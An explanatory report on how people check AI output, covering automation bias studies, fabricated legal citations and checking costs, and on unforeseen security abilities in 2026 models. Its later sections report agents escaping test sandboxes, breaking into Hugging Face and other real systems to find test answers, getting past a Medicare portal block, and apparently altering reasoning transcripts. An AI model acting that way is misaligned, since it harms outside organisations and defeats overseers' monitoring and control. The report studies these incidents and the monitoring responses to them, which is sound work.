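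Research conclusions take a lot of work to check because readers have to reconstruct the argument. Ma (2026) explains in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that authors know which evidence and assumptions support each claim, but a paper turns those connections into prose. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint" that links each claim to its support. Authors would do the extra work once, and every later reader would save time.

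Deployers can likewise ask for outputs that are easy to check. If the contract firm's model gives the page and sentence for each termination date, a check might cost $1 instead of $5. The break-even error rate would then fall from 2.8% to about 0.6%, so checking the dates would be worth the cost even with a much more accurate model. The firm would still need a separate search for amendments.

| Output | First check | What can still be wrong | Further check |
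|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Formalise it and run Lean | The formal statement, or the written argument | Have an expert read the statement, its definitions and any steps to be reused |
| Port of an existing program | Run the existing tests, and give both versions the same inputs | Behaviour that no test covers | Use tests the agent can't see, and review the riskiest code |
| New program | Run tests that someone else wrote from the requirements | The requirements, or cases nobody thought of | Try it on real work where mistakes are easy to undo |
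| Report of a security flaw | Run an exploit on the original and repaired versions | How serious the flaw is, and whether there are others | Ask the program's maintainers |
| Date or figure from a document | Open the passage and confirm what it refers to | The document itself, or a later amendment | Search for newer and conflicting documents |
| Long report with citations | Trace the claims where an error would cost most | Unchecked claims and missing sources | Ask someone who knows the subject what is missing |
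| Research result | Rerun the code and trace the numbers | Whether the experiment supports the conclusion | Have an expert review the design and the argument |
| Draft with no test or source to settle it | Compare it with answers from models by different companies | Errors the models share, and omissions | Use an expert where an error would be expensive |

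## Do people check as much as they should?

Checking catches errors only if people do it carefully. People often skim an output or accept it unread, especially when it is well written. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research, from which it spread to studies of medical software.

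Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the contract firm's model gives 30 June as a termination date, but the contract says 31 July. A clerk who enters the June date makes an error of commission. If the clerk misses an automatic renewal clause because the model didn't mention it, that is an error of omission.

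Most experiments measure errors of commission, because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes an older example from heart monitoring. When a machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

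### Why attention falls as a system improves

Checking becomes less rewarding as errors become rare. A reviewer who catches 90% of a model's errors finds one in about every 22 outputs if the error rate is 5%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer finds one in about every 222, and may work for days without finding any. Each check that turns up nothing makes the next one feel more like a formality. The employee in Huang and colleagues' model chooses to stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort. A real reviewer may instead keep opening the files but read them less closely, and the firm will still record every check as done.

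Even a small loss of attention can cancel out the benefit of a better model. At an error rate of 5%, the contract firm's model gets 100 dates wrong a month, and reviewers who catch 90% of them let 10 through. If a new release cuts the error rate to 3%, or 60 wrong dates, but the reviewers relax and catch only 80%, 12 get through. The check is also no longer worth its cost, because the lower catch rate raises the break-even error rate from 2.8% to 3.1%, just above the new model's 3%.

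*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues of how radiologists respond to a system they have come to trust. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every participant saw the same 10 correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

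In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Three examples may be too few to create complacency, and ten figures are too few to show how a reviewer's attention changes over months.

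### Judging an answer by how it reads

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by its wording, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' own token probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

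On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Users who mostly ask easy questions would probably overestimate a model's accuracy by less.

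More scepticism would not have helped these participants much, because they lacked the knowledge to tell which answers to reject. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help. They gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, each with a response from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

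| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and three sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as a good safeguard should. Adding sources to an explanation also helped, but people who saw both still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

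Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictions like this in their explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Reading closely therefore helped, but most participants missed or ignored the contradictions.

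### Effort, money and knowledge

Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through. But they also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group. The International AI Safety Report 2026 summarises this experiment.

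Offering participants a £0.75 bonus for being in the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been trying as hard as they could. They caught 82% of errors with mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions to count, and higher pay won't help reviewers who don't understand those rules catch such errors.

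Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI and automation in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference. Still, a firm would be wise not to give all its reviewing to the employee keenest on the tool.

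People also seem to check least when they most need to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to a system as its output gets harder to confirm independently. If this holds for language models, people will catch a smaller share of errors in long and difficult work, where each check already takes a lot of effort.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

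Training in using AI doesn't seem to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

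Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The graders did not know which group a physician was in. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

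Half of the cases contained an error, which is far more than a physician would tolerate from a real product. The high error rate might have made some participants suspicious, in which case the trial understates the effect of a rare error. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that physicians would do better on their own.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

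The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of the 46 did worse. Some of the improvement may have come from considering each question twice. Citation support was also a useful sign of whether CORA was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians judged at least one citation supportive, and on 65.8% of the others.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported CORA's answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which citations looked supportive, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible. But the result suggests that glancing at a citation is a weak check.

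### Good advice that people reject

Physicians in the same study made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. CORA was right in 171 cases in which the physician had been wrong. Physicians adopted its answer in 110 of those cases and rejected it in the other 61. They gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 cases.

The published counts also show that the physicians could have used the system better. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have done better by accepting every answer unread than by using their judgement, which made them right 82.6% of the time. Always choosing correctly between the two answers would have raised that to 94.0%. Judgement could therefore have improved on CORA's accuracy, but these physicians did not yet know when to use it. Accepting every answer would also mean accepting CORA's most dangerous mistakes,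 and average accuracy doesn't reflect that danger.

An earlier trial with GPT-4 found a similar loss. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to the model and others only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, access brought no statistically significant improvement, even though GPT-4 did very well when researchers tested it alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

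Underreliance is harder for an organisation to notice than overreliance, because people may complain when an employee accepts a wrong answer but not when an employee ignores a right one. A firm that records rejected outputs can later check a sample to see how many were right.

### Do users check what matters to them?

People may be less careful in experiments than in their own affairs. Participants in an online study gain little by finding the right answer, so it can be sensible for them to accept a plausible one. In everyday use, people report adjusting how much they check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries. Among the LLM users, 38% said they always checked the information they received, 51% said they checked selectively, and 11% said they never checked. A quarter described checking more when a mistake would have worse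 consequences. One trusted ChatGPT completely when it was "ok to be wrong", but checked anything needed for a university essay.

This is roughly what the break-even rule recommends, but self-reports are weak evidence of behaviour. Some people who claimed to check everything also accepted the model's summaries uncritically. The survey's background section cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on such outputs without checking their accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, which tracked clicks, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

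*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides better evidence, from a trial in real clinics. Software did hardly better than chance at distinguishing physicians' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who had not, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians apparently did not copy the chatbot's assessments into their own, which is evidence against blind acceptance. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, so the result does not show that they checked its assessments carefully.

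Even people who want to check can find it difficult. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models for tasks they had already planned. Unclear sources and answers that didn't match their cited sources made checking harder. ChatGPT sometimes gave references within the text, sometimes only in a list and sometimes not at all. Google's Gemini had a function for double-checking its answers, but none of the participants who used Gemini tried it.

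### What helps, and at what price

A common recommendation is that people decide before they see the advice. They then have their own answer to compare with it, and any disagreement shows them where to look. Chanda and colleagues used this order and accuracy rose, but they had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't say how much the order contributed. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

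Employees who work out an answer before seeing the model's have to do the whole task. At the contract firm, finding a date by hand costs $12 and checking the model's date costs $5. Having employees find every date themselves first would cost $24,000 a month, so the firm would have little reason to pay for the model. Doing it for 100 randomly chosen contracts would cost $1,200, and comparing the two sets of dates would help the firm estimate the model's current error rate.

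Showing the model's uncertainty is easier, provided the uncertainty is informative. Steyvers and colleagues had models write versions of their explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's token probabilities. With these responses, participants were better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers did not improve. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one, so it is useful mainly to someone who can look the answer up or pass the case to an expert.

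Misleading confidence labels remove nearly all the benefit of advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles alone, then again with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about a quarter. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label fitted the advice (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading.

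Misleading labels made people more likely both to reject right advice and to follow wrong advice. When people's own first answer was wrong, the odds ratio for rejecting right advice rather than accepting it was 0.54 with a fitting label and 6.29 with a misleading one. The equivalent ratio for giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46. All participants saw eight helpful labels and seven misleading ones, yet they still followed the labels. Deployers should therefore test a model's confidence figures before displaying them, because users are unlikely to notice that the figures are unreliable.

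Sources that are easy to open seem to help, but opening them takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes per question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. They were right 60.1% of the time with an opened source and 49.2% without. If opening the source caused the whole improvement, each additional right answer took about nine and a half extra minutes. The real effect may be smaller, since careful people are probably more likely to open sources.

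When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were still right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. A link to a long web page leaves the reader to find the relevant passage, so a reference to the exact sentence should work better.

Explanations are the most popular remedy but the least dependable. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. This finding and the results from Kim and colleagues give good reason not to count an explanation as a check.

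### More output for the same reviewers

All of these remedies take time, and language models can increase the amount of work that people have to review. On software teams, a developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before merging the change into the main version. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer with AI tools. The share that teams merged stayed flat, and so did the share they later undid.

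Suppose a team used to spend 100 hours a month reviewing 400 pull requests, or 15 minutes on each. With 836 requests and the same number of hours, it has about 7 minutes for each. Still spending 15 minutes on each would take another 109 hours a month, which could use up much of the time the developers saved.

The flat rates are somewhat reassuring, because if AI tools had filled the programs with code that obviously failed, reviewers would have rejected or later undone more of it. But a flat merge rate has at least two possible explanations. The code may have been as good and the reviewers as careful as before, or reviewers may have had less time and approved requests they would once have questioned.

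The revert rate alone doesn't show whether people check enough, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Developers often repair a fault with a further change instead, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Even if the rate stays flat, the number of faults can grow as a team merges more changes. A team that merged 1,000 changes a month and reverted 20 would now merge 2,090 and revert about 42. To find out whether its reviews have become weaker, a team could record how long the reviews take and plant some known errors, as the contract firm does to measure its catch rate.

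### Who answers for an unchecked output

Invented citations in court filings are the best-documented result of failing to check AI output. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material fabricated by AI. It had passed 1,000 cases by spring 2026, and it shows that the problem continued long after the first cases made headlines in 2023. The database can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because it leaves out fabrications that no court noticed and filings in which lawyers used AI without trouble.

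In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief she had drafted with AI and not checked properly. The cost of checking can't explain such failures. If looking up a case costs $2 and citing an invented one costs $2,500, checking is worthwhile whenever more than 0.08% of the cited cases are invented, even before counting the damage to the client and the lawyer's reputation. But a lawyer who doesn't suspect that a model can invent a case has no reason to compare these costs.

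Large organisations with formal review procedures make the same mistake. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book his colleague had never written. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The government department said the report's recommendations were unchanged, but a reader who finds invented sources has little reason to trust the rest of the evidence.

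In both examples, the people who used the model had a professional duty to check its output, which customers do not have. A Canadian ruling from February 2024 concerned one such customer, Jake Moffatt, who had asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

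Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's reply. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal also took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website and that a customer has no reason to know that one part of the site is more accurate than another. The airline had to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

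The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. But its reasoning didn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so a company with a much more capable model could face the same argument. If other courts agree, companies will have to pay customers who believe a chatbot's wrong answer, even if it came with a link to the correct one.

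## What can go wrong when a model has abilities nobody anticipated?

Checking a model's outputs protects people from its mistakes, but much less so when the model succeeds at something harmful. Unanticipated abilities make this more likely in three ways. Users may find harmful uses that the developer did not test for, much as players of AI Dungeon found uses its makers had not intended. Safeguards designed for a weaker model may fail to contain a stronger one. An agent may also act outside its assigned scope because its developers didn't think it could and so hadn't prevented it.

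The clearest examples from 2026 come from computer security, where models that are good at fixing flaws in code tend to be good at exploiting them too.

### A general-purpose model with security skills

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

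*Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blog post, quotes Anthropic's security researchers as calling the model's cybersecurity skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

Outsiders can't confirm this, because only Anthropic knows what the training contained. Another blog post, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), suggests instead that the skills probably came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's successful attempts. If general improvement is enough, every developer that builds a better coding model will also build a better attacker, even unintentionally. If special training was necessary, a developer could decide against it, and would at least know what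 to test for.

Independent tests supported part of Anthropic's account. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

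An ability too unreliable for a firm to use can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model completes a harmful task three times in ten, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

Real networks are harder targets than the simulation, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit on computation, so it may have got further with more.

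At first, the model failed to complete the institute's second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. A model that fails ten times could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, by the formula used earlier for contracts without errors.

### A leap in skill or in spending?

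Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it, both of which an attacker needs to do. It measured progress by combining about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had held, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the full interval. Security teams that extrapolated the trend could have foreseen such a model, but they would have expected more time to prepare.

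OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI found that people who argued it was as good as Mythos Preview had used either an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

Two harder tests that appeared after the April announcement showed a larger difference (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 21 of them. No other model achieved that on any of the flaws with the same harness, although one did on two flaws with a private harness. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran its own models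 on both tests, but ExploitBench's academic developers verified the results for their benchmark.

ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress. Every model could trigger the flaws, newer ones got somewhat further, and only Mythos Preview reliably completed the later stages. This resembles the ten-step tasks described earlier, in which steady improvement at each step produces a sudden rise in completed tasks. Before these tests existed, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. A developer that relied only on public benchmarks could have released it without knowing how much its abilities had changed.

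The sceptics have a stronger case about the ability to find flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis that calls for urgent government action, acknowledges that models already had sophisticated security skills throughout 2025. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview's modest result on curl, described earlier, also fits this view.

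Spending explains part of the rise as well. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. If the organisations searched three times as hard as before, the model would have needed to find only 20% more flaws for the same effort to produce the May figure. Nobody can yet separate the effect of spending from that of the model's ability, because no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code is hard enough.

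Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in developing exploits and perhaps a smaller one in finding software flaws, where its main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The distinction affects how much protection a restricted release gives. If finding flaws depended mainly on how much was spent, a well-funded attacker could find many of the same ones with models already on sale.

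### Access for selected users first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before models with similar skills became common. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

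A developer can also release a model widely while restricting one of its abilities. In Claude Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers look for requests that involve hacking and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on security tests. Testers found these safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering security professionals three levels of access, with less blocking for those who qualify.

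These restrictions are useful only for a short time. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. People can also get around the restrictions. *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), a briefing by the advisory firm SingerLewak, describes reports that someone gained unauthorised access to the model through an outside supplier. By the end of April, Anthropic had not named the supplier or explained the failure.

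### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

The developers' own tests then showed what can happen when safeguards lag behind a model's abilities. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could develop exploits. It believed that its test environment isolated the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had also turned off the safeguards used in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

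OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May, but the staff who later led the response did not know how significant the activity was. Heavy use by the agents caused an outage on 4 July. Security staff repaired the system and testing resumed, but by 8 July agents were online and exchanging messages again.

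On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, which connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. This was 55 days after the first internet access.

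The agents appear to have been trying to finish a task, not do damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they had read that the test also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

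OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they used ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. With enough tasks, though, rare break-ins still occur. If 5% of runs without those protections led to a break-in, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave about five in every 10,000.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This test favours the monitors, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at detecting that type of behaviour.

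### Other agents that reached real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to retrieve a secret from another machine. Their instructions said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests.

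The earliest of these runs took place in April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The review identified all three incidents in a day. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

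The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic finds the newest model's response somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

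Random spot checks would probably have missed all six runs, since a sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including even one. To find failures this rare, a developer has to search all its records automatically and know what to search for.

In the third case, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, not taking part in a security exercise. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

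OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government is also investigating why its own systems did not detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The public learned of the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra too.

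| Incident | What people assumed | When it began | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The test environment was sealed, and agents would work separately | Internet access on 26 May; break-in on 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 55 days from internet access until OpenAI made the connection |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | The exercises had no internet access | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review of old records | About three months for the earliest |
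| Medicare statistics portal | Blocking a request would be enough to keep an agent out | 18 June | OpenAI, in a review of old records | 84 days until it told the government |

Companies that deploy agents should probably pay most attention to the Medicare case, although it did the least harm. The other agents had instructions to attack something and attacked the wrong target, but this one had an ordinary research question, which a company might assign without thinking about security.

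### How developers respond

Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Tests can't reliably show that a model lacks an ability, so developers sometimes treat a model as dangerous when they can't rule out that it is. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections to keep it from helping with weapons. OpenAI did the same in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity.

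The break-even rule for checks can be adapted to this decision. Let q be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, H the harm if the developer releases it without restrictions, d the share of that harm the restrictions would prevent, and C their cost in lost benefits. Restricting the model is worthwhile when:

q × d × H > C

Suppose restricting a model would cost $100 million and, if the model has a harmful ability, would prevent half of a $10 billion loss. The restrictions are worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that the model has the ability, so a developer that is 95% sure it doesn't should still restrict it. But nobody can estimate the loss well for an ability that has never been widely available, and the break-even chance depends on that estimate. If the loss were $1 billion, the break-even chance would be 20%.

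In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level. Two days later, it began gradually releasing the model, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

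After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also changed how it supervises models before release. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. This addresses the failure in May, when people saw the early signs but did not pass them on effectively.

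Monitoring also has limits. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter their reasoning transcripts, and Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to review the records were very unreliable.

A developer can also stop work. Anthropic halted all its security tests on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It paused training again in September after another agent escaped. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

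### OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy

OpenAI sets out its rules in its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is at the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and at the Critical level if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It also needs them while developing a Critical model, so the Critical level is more relevant to accidents inside a company. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so the framework may change.

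Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version keeps some thresholds but relies mainly on published plans for improving safety and reports assessing the overall risk from the company's models. The company also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

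| | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Anthropic's policy (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Levels of capability, with safeguards required at each | Reports on overall risk and plans for reducing it |
| When the company should hold back | When safeguards are inadequate for the model's level | When safeguards are inadequate and it has a significant lead |
| Effect of competition | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Without a significant lead, Anthropic no longer promises to pause |
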